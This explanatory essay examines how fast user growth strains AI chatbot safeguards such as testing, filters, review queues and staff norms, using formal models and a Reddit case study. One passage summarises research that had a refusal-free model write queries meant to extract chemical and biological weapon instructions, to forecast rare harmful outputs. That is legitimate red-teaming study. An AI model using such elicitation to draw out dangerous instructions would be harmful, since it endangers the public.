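# How fast user growth affects the norms and safety processes of AI products

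## What guards an AI product, and what growth could do to it

A consumer chatbot answers typed or spoken requests with a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best known. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude compete with it. People use these products for homework and coding, but also for help with illnesses and emotional crises, so a bad answer can harm them. The companies therefore add safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm.

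A newcomer surge, a sudden and large rise in the number of new users, might weaken those safeguards by straining a company's computers or staff. It might also wear down norms, the shared expectations about acceptable behaviour, written or not, that users or employees hold. This worry is older than chatbots. Veterans of Usenet, a discussion network that predates the web, still talk about the "Eternal September" of 1993, when newcomers began to arrive faster than the regulars could teach them manners. The worry came up again in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Whether computers, staff or norms fail first depends on what each safeguard relies on.

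### The safeguards in order

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the company's safety work into two stages of training, evaluation before release, and monitoring afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists much the same layers, but adds writing usage policies at the start and searching for new kinds of misuse at the end. Both documents are companies' descriptions of their own practice, and they don't establish how well the layers work.

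The first safeguard is training. OpenAI filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data, and a later stage of training shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Every copy of the model has whatever protection this provides, so extending it to more users takes no extra labour. But a larger public will make more varied requests, including some that nobody prepared the model for.

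Pre-release testing checks a model or feature before the public can use it. At OpenAI this includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Anthropic also brings in outside experts to probe particular policy topics, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. The cost of testing depends on how many models a company releases and hardly at all on how many people use them. But testing can miss rare faults. If a fault appeared in one conversation in a million, testers who ran 100,000 ordinary conversations would have a little under a 10 percent chance of seeing it at least once, while a public that held a billion conversations would see it about a thousand times. Red teamers improve those odds by looking where they expect trouble, but this helps only with the kinds of faults someone has anticipated.

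After launch, automatic filters take over. Most are classifiers, programs that score text, images or audio for signs of forbidden material. OpenAI runs its own classifiers in real time and also uses hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A router sends the sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to a model better suited to handle them. Companies scale filters by adding computers, and twice as many conversations need roughly twice the computing power.

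A shortage of computers also limits growth by itself. *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram* (Chow, 2023) reported that in early 2023 OpenAI was turning many users away with a message that ChatGPT was at capacity. A shortage of reviewers doesn't limit growth this way, because the product keeps answering while the review backlog builds up unseen.

That backlog would form in human review, where people read flagged conversations and decide what to do about them. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a queue in which staff rank cases for review, partly to audit the automatic systems and partly to settle the doubtful cases. If the filters flag a constant share of conversations, the queue grows in step with use. The company can then hire, let the queue lengthen, or flag less. Hiring takes time, and people in trust and safety, the field that deals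 with unwanted content and behaviour online, doubt that it is enough. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, said on a podcast that most trust and safety workers would not name hiring more of themselves as the solution (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025), in *Scaling Laws*).

Account enforcement relies on both software and people. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises businesses that build on Claude to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. Software can apply such a threshold automatically, but working out whether forty accounts belong to one fraudster takes an investigator. Identifying repeat violations also depends on an account's history. New accounts have none, so during a surge the company knows least about a growing share of its users.

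The last safeguard is correction after an incident, in which staff find the cause, change the model or the policy, test the change and release it. OpenAI's work on conversations with people in distress suggests that this can take weeks and require experts. On 2 September 2025 the company previewed 120 days of improvements, with advice from more than 90 physicians in 30 countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Eight weeks later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standard. OpenAI set the standard and measured the result itself, but the improvement is large.

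Some harms take longer than that just to notice. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, presumably builds up over months. A company can't learn what six months of daily use does to people until someone has used the product daily for six months, and adding computers or staff won't shorten the wait.

### How fast the products have grown

On 6 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's page for the event also gave the 800 million figure (OpenAI, 2025). About 300 million of the increase came in the six months or so before the conference, since Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* put the total at 500 million at the end of March 2025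 and 700 million in August.

Growth then slowed in percentage terms. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and on 28 July The Information reported that it was still just short of a billion, seven months behind the company's target. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which reads like a total for all its products. On stage that day, Altman said 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, as reported by Rocha (2026) in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. The two statements agree only if almost everyone who uses an OpenAI product also uses ChatGPT. It is safer to treat 1.2 billion as the total for all OpenAI products.

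The often-repeated figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in January 2023, two months after launch, came from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. That figure, which Chow reported, counted people who used ChatGPT at least once that month. Altman's 100 million for 2023 counted weekly users, which is a harder total to reach.

The Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and had passed a billion by 11 August 2026, when Google published *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) calculated a 54 percent rise from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The app grew fastest before that, from 90 million users in October 2024 to 350 million in March 2025, according to court documents cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+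 million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). Gemini's monthly count can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

Users also come to a product in different ways. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributed most of the adoption to the app's installation on Android devices. People who come across an assistant on a phone may well want different things from it than people who went looking for one, and may well know less about its faults.

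All these totals are net of people who leave, so the number of newcomers in any period is at least as large as the rise in the total and possibly much larger. Counts of newcomers would be better for studying surges.

### Four claims about growth

"Growth makes AI products less safe" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The plainest is that growth raises the harm count, the number of harmful events. The harm rate is that number divided by users or by conversations, so with a rate per user

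harm count = harm rate × number of users.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show indicators of suicide or self-harm. That is 1.2 million people out of 800 million, while the same share of 100 million would be 150,000. OpenAI calls its estimates rough, and they count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Harms that ChatGPT does cause also increase with the number of users if the rate stays the same. When users increase eightfold, the rate has to fall by 87.5 percent to keep the number of harms level. OpenAI reported a 65 to 80 percent cut in bad responses, which would offset roughly a three- to fivefold increase in users if harm fell in proportion.

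A researcher can establish this first claim just by counting cases of harm over time, using a fixed definition. A rising count matters to the people harmed and to whoever has to help them, but it is not evidence that any safeguard has weakened.

That would require a rise in the harm rate, which is a stronger claim and harder to prove. The rate could rise because each safeguard works less well under load, or because new users are younger or more vulnerable than earlier ones. In the second case, the average risk rises even though no individual's risk has changed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need separate harm rates for early and late joiners, before and during the surge, and a comparison group that did not go through it. A natural experiment might provide that group. This is an event that the people affected did not choose and that researchers can treat as if they had assigned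 it.

Iyer recalled that his team at Meta reduced its measures of bullying and hate speech to fairly low numbers, partly because the company had defined the problem itself, but users kept complaining of harms that the definitions left out. He would rather ask users whether they have been bullied than count breaches of a bullying policy. Counting breaches is even less reliable during a surge in users, because overworked reviewers confirm fewer cases, so the official rate can fall while the true rate rises.

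The third claim is that growth delays detection. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, considers unintended harm inevitable at sufficient scale and emphasizes how quickly a company detects it and responds. This is the opinion of a former trust and safety director and isn't backed by measurements, but the speed of detection and response is the right thing to measure. Measuring it would require the dates when a harm first occurred, when the company received the first report, when someone there understood the problem, and when the fix was released. Companies hold most of those dates, and outsiders have to piece them together.

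User growth could help or hinder efforts to find and fix faults. With more users, a rare fault should turn up sooner and more often, but reports of it join a longer queue. For slow harms, growth may not change the delay before they are noticed, but may expose more people in the meantime. If a version of ChatGPT released at the end of March 2025 had caused a harm that took six months to appear, it could have reached many of the 300 million people added to the weekly total before anyone could recognise it.

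The last claim, that growth changes norms, needs separate evidence for users and staff. For users, the evidence should show whether people who join in a surge behave differently from existing users, and whether existing users start to behave like them. Chatbot users mostly do not see one another's conversations, so they have fewer chances to pick up habits from each other than forum members do. Staff norms include how much testing is enough and whether a worried engineer can delay a launch. Internal documents, testimony and launch records from before and after a surge would help show whether these norms changed. Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether growth caused the change, because fast growth usually comes with money and competition. In February 2023, Chow raised the possibility that the race set off by ChatGPT would lead its competitors to cut corners. If it did, norms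 may have slipped even at companies that were hardly growing.

### Ways of letting people in by steps

Staged access is any plan that lets people use a product in steps and not all at once. It has four common forms:

- A waitlist is a queue of applicants whom the company admits in batches, usually without checking who they are.
- An invitation system admits only people who have a code or a request from the company or from an existing user.
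- Vetted access admits only people or organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked.
- A gradual rollout gives a new version to a small, often random, share of existing users before the rest.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 looks like vetted access. Rijo reported that the company at first restricted the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders. A waitlist mainly slows arrivals, which gives reviewers and investigators time and limits how many people are exposed before a slow harm becomes visible. A gradual rollout does nothing about a surge of newcomers, since the users are already there, but it limits how many of them receive a faulty update. If the company chooses those users at random, it can also compare them with users who don't have the update yet.

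Companies can also admit everyone but restrict what newcomers may do. Iyer gave the example of rate limits that stop new, untrusted accounts on a social network from contacting large numbers of people. ChatGPT's capacity message of early 2023 held down use for a while, but it fits neither group, because it appeared when the servers were at capacity and who got in depended on when they logged on.

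## What formal models predict when users grow faster than safeguards

Simple arithmetic is enough to work out what share of a growing product's users are new, how fast a review queue builds up, and how many failures could still occur after a test finds none. Predicting whether norms hold when many people join, or whether a slower release would be better, requires models with more assumptions, and the answer can depend on a single one of them.

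### How many users are new

Suppose that a product grows exponentially, which means by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, and that nobody leaves. Write g for the growth rate and e for the mathematical constant 2.718. A time T ago, the product had e^(−gT) times as many users as it has now. Everyone else has joined since, so

share of users who joined within time T = 1 − e^(−gT).

If the number of users doubles in eight months, about 40 percent of them joined in the past six months. If the number grows by 50 percent in a year, the share is about 18 percent. Products have grown at roughly both rates. ChatGPT grew from 500 million to 800 million weekly users in 2025, a rate that doubles the number of users in about nine months, and the Gemini app's latest yearly growth was 54 percent.

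The formula does not include the product's size, so a product that doubles every eight months has the same share of newcomers at a million users as at a billion. The share rises only when growth speeds up. The number of newcomers, however, also depends on size. A product with 100 million users that doubles in eight months has about 40 million who joined in the past six months, while one with 1.2 billion users that grows by 50 percent a year has about 220 million. Habits will be harder to pass on in the smaller product, because it has fewer established users for each newcomer, but the larger product's staff will have far more unfamiliar accounts to deal with.

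If users leave at a rate q, regardless of how long they have used the product, it must attract more people to reach the same total, and the exponent becomes −(g + q)T. Losing 5 percent of users a month raises the 40 percent to 56 percent and the 18 percent to 40 percent, so even a product with modest net growth can consist largely of newcomers. Returning users have the opposite effect, because a weekly count treats someone who comes back after a year's absence as an addition, although that person isn't new.

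There is also a limit to how much a larger share of newcomers can raise the harm rate. If newcomers are twice as likely to come to harm as established users, an increase in their share from 18 to 40 percent raises the overall rate by about 19 percent. For the same shift to raise the overall rate by half, newcomers would have to be nearly five times as likely to come to harm. If a company saw a rise that large and its newcomers were only moderately more vulnerable, it would have reason to suspect that a safeguard was failing.

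### Whether norms survive growth

Newcomers weaken a norm only if they arrive without it and are slow to pick it up. Harrison and Carroll have simulated this process in business firms, in work that began in 1991. Each simulated employee has a level of enculturation, meaning how far that person has absorbed the firm's culture. The model has three components: hiring, which sets newcomers' starting levels; socialisation, through which employees absorb the culture; and turnover, which removes employees.

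One equation for the average member, much simpler than the simulations, is enough to show how these forces compete. Let C be the average level of enculturation, from 0 to 1, and let newcomers arrive at a lower level C₀. Socialisation closes the gap to full enculturation at a rate s. The firm grows at rate g and people quit at rate q, so newcomers enter at rate g + q. Then

change in C per year = s(1 − C) − (g + q)(C − C₀).

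The first term pulls the average up and the second dilutes it. They balance when

C = [s + (g + q)C₀] / (s + g + q).

Suppose s is 1 per year, so that a newcomer closes about 63 percent of the gap in the first year. Suppose also that newcomers start at 0.3 and people quit at a rate of 0.2 per year. The average settles at 0.88 with no growth and at 0.61 if the firm doubles in size every eight months. Rapid growth therefore lowers the average to a new stable level, and the average climbs back towards 0.88 once growth ends.

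That fairly comforting result depends on s staying constant. If socialisation relies on experienced people taking newcomers aside, a surge leaves each of them with more newcomers to look after, so s falls just as g rises. The outcome is worse if members learn only from one another and everyone has equal influence. When a veteran and a newcomer each move halfway towards the other, their average doesn't change, so the upward pull disappears from the equation and C falls to C₀. This is roughly what Usenet's veterans complained of. In this model, a norm survives indefinite growth only if something keeps pulling people towards a fixed standard and that pull keeps pace with their numbers. Written rules that software enforces can do this more easily than mentors can.

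The equation also assumes that people quit at random, which is often wrong. Suppose a firm hires ten people who take to its culture and ten who don't. Within a year, one of the first ten and six of the others leave. Of the 13 who remain, nine fit the culture, or 69 percent, up from 50. High turnover can therefore strengthen a norm if it mostly removes people who reject it. It can also weaken the norm if the people most attached to the old ways leave in disgust.

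Some results of the full simulations are counterintuitive. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison (2002) let every member influence every other, with the strength of each tie changing according to how culturally similar the two people were. The network settled into a stable pattern that persisted as individuals came and went. When the starting strength of ties depended on the cohorts in which people had joined, higher turnover strengthened the network and made influence more equal. They concluded that this kind of influence promotes cultural stability.

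Growth had worse effects in simulations of merged firms, which used an established model of the same process. Growing firms blended their two cultures more slowly and shrinking firms blended them faster, but both took longer to recover their culture than firms of constant size. Growth and turnover therefore need to be treated separately, even though both bring in new people. A firm with high turnover but a steady size loses some of the people who don't fit its culture, while a growing firm may only add people.

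These simulations apply most directly to the staff of an AI company, who work together and can learn from colleagues how much testing is enough. They apply less well to chatbot users, who rarely see how others behave. Because the employees are simulated, the results can show that a culture might survive fast growth under stated conditions, but not how often real companies meet those conditions.

### When reviewers fall behind

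Human review is easier to model, because cases and working hours can be counted. Take a product whose filters flag a constant share of conversations, and a team that can review c cases a day. When more cases than that arrive, the excess goes into a backlog. If arrivals start out level with capacity and then grow exponentially at a daily rate g, the backlog after t days is

backlog = c × [(e^(gt) − 1)/g − t].

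Suppose that the team can handle 10,000 cases a day and that usage doubles every eight months. The last column below shows how long a newly flagged case would wait if the team took cases in order of arrival.

| Days since arrivals matched capacity | New cases per day | Backlog | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,900 | 13,000 | 1.3 days |
| 90 | 12,900 | 126,000 | 13 days |
| 180 | 16,700 | 552,000 | 55 days |

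In the early stages the backlog grows with the square of time, so tripling the time makes it about nine times as large. It still looks harmless after a month, when the team is working at full speed, cases arrive only 9 percent faster than it can review them, and the wait is a little over a day. A manager who watches only the number of cases reviewed per day would not see the backlog growing, because that number stays at 10,000 throughout.

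The backlog also remains after growth stops. Suppose growth stops on day 180 and the company immediately doubles its team, which can then handle 20,000 cases a day. Because 16,700 new cases still arrive daily, the team can clear only 3,300 old ones a day, and clearing the backlog takes another five and a half months.

Hiring in step with demand doesn't solve this if recruitment and training take time. Suppose they take three months and the company always hires for current volume. By the time the new reviewers start, volume has grown 30 percent, and the team can handle only 77 percent of what arrives. To keep up, the company would have to hire for the volume it expects three months ahead. If the surge then faded, it would be paying reviewers it didn't need.

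Delays appear even before arrivals exceed capacity, because cases come in bunches. In the textbook model of a single queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If a reviewer can handle 100 cases a day and receives 80, each case takes 72 minutes on average to be decided. At 95 cases a day it takes nearly five hours, and at 99 a full day. That last increase of only 4 percent in cases makes the delay five times as long. Larger teams cope better, since a free colleague can take the next case, but their delays also rise sharply as they approach capacity.

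If the mix of conversations stays the same, growth multiplies the errors of the filters that supply the queue without changing their precision, which is the share of flagged cases that really break the rules. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, of which one in a thousand breaks a rule, and a filter catches 90 percent of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. It flags 900 bad conversations and 9,990 good ones, so its precision is about 8 percent. With eight million conversations a day, it flags 7,200 bad ones and 79,920 good ones. Every count has grown eightfold, so precision is still about 8 percent, but the filter raises about 70,000 more false alarms a day and misses 800 bad conversations instead of 100.

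A company that tracked only precision would conclude that nothing had changed. But if its team had barely kept up with the original 10,890 flagged cases and stayed the same size, it could now review only one in eight. If reviewers chose cases at random, they would see 900 of the 8,000 bad conversations, or 11 percent, down from 90 percent. Ranking cases by severity would improve on this, possibly by a lot. The company could also raise the filter's threshold to flag fewer conversations, but it would then miss more bad ones.

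In these models, a review backlog is the clearest way for growth to raise the harm rate and not just the harm count. It raises the rate only if reviewers prevent harm, for example by banning an abuser before the next attempt. If automatic systems have already blocked the harmful answer and reviewers only audit them, a backlog delays learning but does much less immediate damage.

A filter's precision stays constant only if the mix of conversations stays the same. If the newcomers in a surge are mostly harmless and the share of bad conversations halves, the same filter's precision falls from 8 to 4 percent, and reviewers spend more of their time on false alarms. If abusers are more common among the newcomers than among existing users, precision rises even as abuse becomes more common, so it is a poor measure of how safe the product is.

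### Failures too rare for a test to find

Pre-release testing has no queue to fall behind on, but a fixed set of tests gives less assurance as the audience grows. Suppose that testers run N conversations and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives almost exactly

upper limit on the failure rate = 3/N.

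The rule of three sets an upper limit of 3/N on the failure rate after N trials without a failure. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, credits the rule to work by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and describes it as very accurate for large N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations.

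For a chatbot, 10,000 clean test conversations put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 240,000 failures across 800 million conversations. Some statisticians prefer a stricter version. Teaching material from the University of York uses the failure rate that would give a clean result only 2.5 percent of the time, which raises the limit to about 3.7 in 10,000, or 295,000 failures. These are upper limits, so the true number might be zero, but the tests alone can't show whether it is zero or 240,000.

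The ceiling on failures rises in proportion to use. With the same 10,000 tests, the ceiling for 100 million conversations would have been 30,000 failures. If use grows eightfold, a company therefore needs eight times as many clean tests to keep the same ceiling on total failures. To lower the ceiling to a single failure in 800 million conversations, it would need 2.4 billion clean tests, or three for every conversation.

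The rule also assumes that test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that testers recognise failures. Red teaming is deliberately non-random, and a surge of new users can also make the test sample unrepresentative if they ask for different things than earlier users did.

Counting only failures discards information about how close other conversations may have come to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that their tests had not yet produced. A language model gives varying answers to the same query, so each query has some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. The method estimates these probabilities for a small set of queries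 and then forecasts the highest probability in a much larger set.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A higher score means a more dangerous query. Then they assume that the top of the distribution has a particular shape, the Gumbel distribution, for which the score exceeded by one query in n obeys a straight-line relation:

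ln(1/n) = a × score + b.

They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst 1 percent of test queries each have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst 0.1 percent at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going ten times further into the tail shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The straight line implies that each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same factor, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore succeed about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent, both far higher than for any query in the test set.

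For the main test, the researchers had a version of Claude trained without refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract instructions for making the substance. They measured how likely four models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability.

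The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method also underestimated the risk less often, 34 percent of the time compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

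The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, even though nearly three quarters of them were off by less than one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. A company that relied on one such forecast would usually be roughly right but sometimes far off, and it would not know which. Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment, closer to real conditions, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term that usable instructions would contain. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about when the worst query would succeed more often than not.

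Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce it. For example, a million different queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

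The method has two problems for a product in the middle of a surge. The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. The researchers expect the line to extend that far, but checking would have taken millions or billions of queries, so they couldn't. More seriously, they drew test queries and "deployment" queries from the same source. The method works well when growth brings more of the same kinds of queries, but they did not test it on growth that brings in a different public, on users who start asking different things, or on attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest building test sets from past use or from a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the product is running.

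### When slow adoption is best

If tests before release can't find every failure, a company or government might slow the spread of a product until it learns more. Two economic models lead to opposite conclusions about whether this makes sense because they are based on opposite assumptions about where that knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether one is coming. If it is, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year, so every quiet year is mildly good news. The probability μ that a disaster lies ahead then falls according to

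change in μ per year = −λμ(1 − μ).

In the numerical example, μ, the estimated probability that a disaster will ever happen, starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

When the disaster comes, some sectors can't go back to the old technology. If η is the probability of getting stuck, a sector should switch when

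yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × total loss if the sector is stuck.

The loss covers all future years, discounted to the present. Sectors where the damage would be small should switch early, and those where it would be large should wait until μ has fallen far enough. The best path is therefore gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

The paper's example assumes that half of the sectors would get stuck, that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and that the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster progress thus calls for a slower path to full adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage when misused and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. However,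 putting the paper's numbers into its formula shows that the first sectors switch sooner with the faster technology, after about nine years instead of about 18.

The 60-year figure shouldn't be taken too literally. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, and the potential losses in their formula become enormous as the growth rate approaches that level, which it nearly reaches at 3.8 percent. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption. The finding that unregulated firms adopt too quickly is more robust, since it requires only that part of the damage falls on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes on use, or a regulatory sandbox that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

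The argument depends largely on irreversibility. If a sector could always switch back, η would be zero, the right-hand side of the rule would also be zero, and it would be best to adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. Consumer chatbots are only partly reversible. A company can withdraw a faulty update within days, as OpenAI did in 2025, but it can't undo a death or give back a year of schooling. Acemoglu and Lensman mention secondary schools as a place where it may be impossible to roll back the use of language models, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

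The other assumption is that knowledge about harms arrives over time, regardless of how many people use the technology. The authors argue that society can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and asks what changes if people can learn about harms only through use.

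His model has two periods. A planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1 for the first period. If the technology is harmful, the probability that the harm shows itself in that period is also x. If nothing shows, the planner lowers the probability of harm from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

If μ starts at 20 percent, a quiet period lowers it only to about 18 percent at 10 percent adoption, but to 11 percent at half adoption and to zero at full adoption. With no adoption, μ stays at 20 percent however long the planner waits. The planner then learns nothing by waiting, which removes the main reason to delay.

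Let b be the benefit of full adoption per period, d the damage if the technology is harmful (with d larger than b), and δ the weight given to the second period. If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption is best whenever

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

If it is irreversible and the planner still expects to adopt fully after a quiet first period, the payoff peaks at

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

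limited to the range from 0 to 1. Both results follow from the payoff functions in Gans's January 2024 manuscript, whose printed versions of the two formulas contain algebraic slips.

With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a δ of 0.9, the technology is worth adopting at a 20 percent probability of harm even if nobody can learn from using it. With learning through use, the planner still adopts it fully if adoption is reversible, but only to 69 percent if it isn't. At a 26 percent probability of harm, the expected damage slightly exceeds the benefit, so the planner would not adopt the technology without learning. With learning, the planner adopts it fully if adoption is reversible and to 47 percent if it isn't.

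Gans summarises how learning affects first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody can learn, roughly as follows. Here, an optimist would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
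| In the lab, with time | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists don't change |

Slow adoption is therefore best when the damage would be large and hard to reverse and when people can learn about the risks without using the technology much. The case for it weakens as learning comes to depend on use. Which situation applies to AI depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but they are much less able to show what happens to a school when every pupil has a chatbot. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, includes the cost of misinformation and the disruption of education among its examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

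Even so, learning through use doesn't always require use by everyone. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to adoption, so that going from 90 to 100 percent reveals as much as going from zero to 10. This is far from true for faults that affect single conversations. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, 1 percent of 800 million conversations will contain about eight cases, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9 percent. The other 99 percent would add a lot of exposure and very little knowledge. Small trials can capture most of the benefit of learning, which makes partial releases attractive. Mass use adds knowledge mainly about the harms it causes itself, such as a change in what schools can assess.

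For harms that build up over months, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption comes closer to the truth, because extra users don't shorten the wait.

Gans's planner also learns of a harm as soon as it appears, but a company has to notice it first. In the queue with 552,000 unread cases, a report of a new kind of harm waits 55 days before anyone reads it.

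## Online communities after a sudden surge of newcomers

Outsiders can't read most chatbot conversations, so they can't easily study how a surge of new users changes what people say. Discussion sites are easier to study because members write in public and their messages often stay online for years. Several of these sites have taken in very large numbers of newcomers within weeks, and researchers have compared how people behaved before and after.

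Sudden surges of newcomers are called "Eternal September" after a case on Usenet that is known from people's recollections. Every September, a new class of university students got access to Usenet and annoyed the regulars until they learned the local customs or left. Then America Online, a popular online service, opened Usenet to its customers, and the newcomers kept coming. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) dates this to September 1993, while *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) dates it to 1994. Both papers repeat the view that it did lasting damage, but neither cites a measurement of how people behaved before and after. A plausible explanation for the damage is that the regulars had months to teach each year's students before the next group came, but America Online's customers arrived without a pause.

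### How NoSleep coped

Better evidence comes from Reddit, a site made up of topic-based communities called subreddits. Members post, comment and vote messages up or down, and volunteer moderators can delete messages and ban people. Reddit used to automatically subscribe every new user to a list of default subreddits, so a subreddit added to the list could expect a large influx of newcomers.

NoSleep, a subreddit for original horror stories, had about 240,000 subscribers when it joined Reddit's list of default subreddits on 7 May 2014. That number doubled in less than a month. The newcomers had to learn an unusual norm, that everyone on NoSleep must treat the stories as true. Readers break the rules if they ask whether a story really happened or compliment the author on it.

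Kiene and colleagues interviewed 12 people from NoSleep, four of them moderators, for an average of 47 minutes. One said that the community had "gotten bigger but not necessarily worse", and none described a mass departure of writers or moderators. Based on the interviews, the researchers proposed three reasons why the community coped.

Its moderators enforced the rules strictly and consistently. About a dozen were in place when the surge began, and they used a private subreddit to agree on announcements and decisions. They had also recruited new moderators because they knew the surge was coming, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Surviving an “Eternal September”*, a summary by the researchers' own group.

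Ordinary members enforced the rules too. When a newcomer broke the illusion, regulars reported the comment to the moderators or downvoted it until Reddit hid it. The moderators therefore did not have to catch every violation quickly.

Software handled much of the remaining moderation. A program called AutoModerator detected simple violations and dealt with many of them without human help. Another tool limited each user to one story every 24 hours, which capped the disruption any newcomer could cause. The comment box displayed a reminder of the rules before users typed.

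Strict moderation had drawbacks. After the surge, the moderators banned supernatural stories to push newcomers towards believable ones, which annoyed experienced writers who felt they could make a demon convincing. One writer told the interviewers that he now contributed less often, and another member found the comments stilted. Kiene and colleagues warn that measures that prevent a short-term disaster may be hard to undo once growth slows, and they cite research linking stricter enforcement on Wikipedia with the loss of newcomers.

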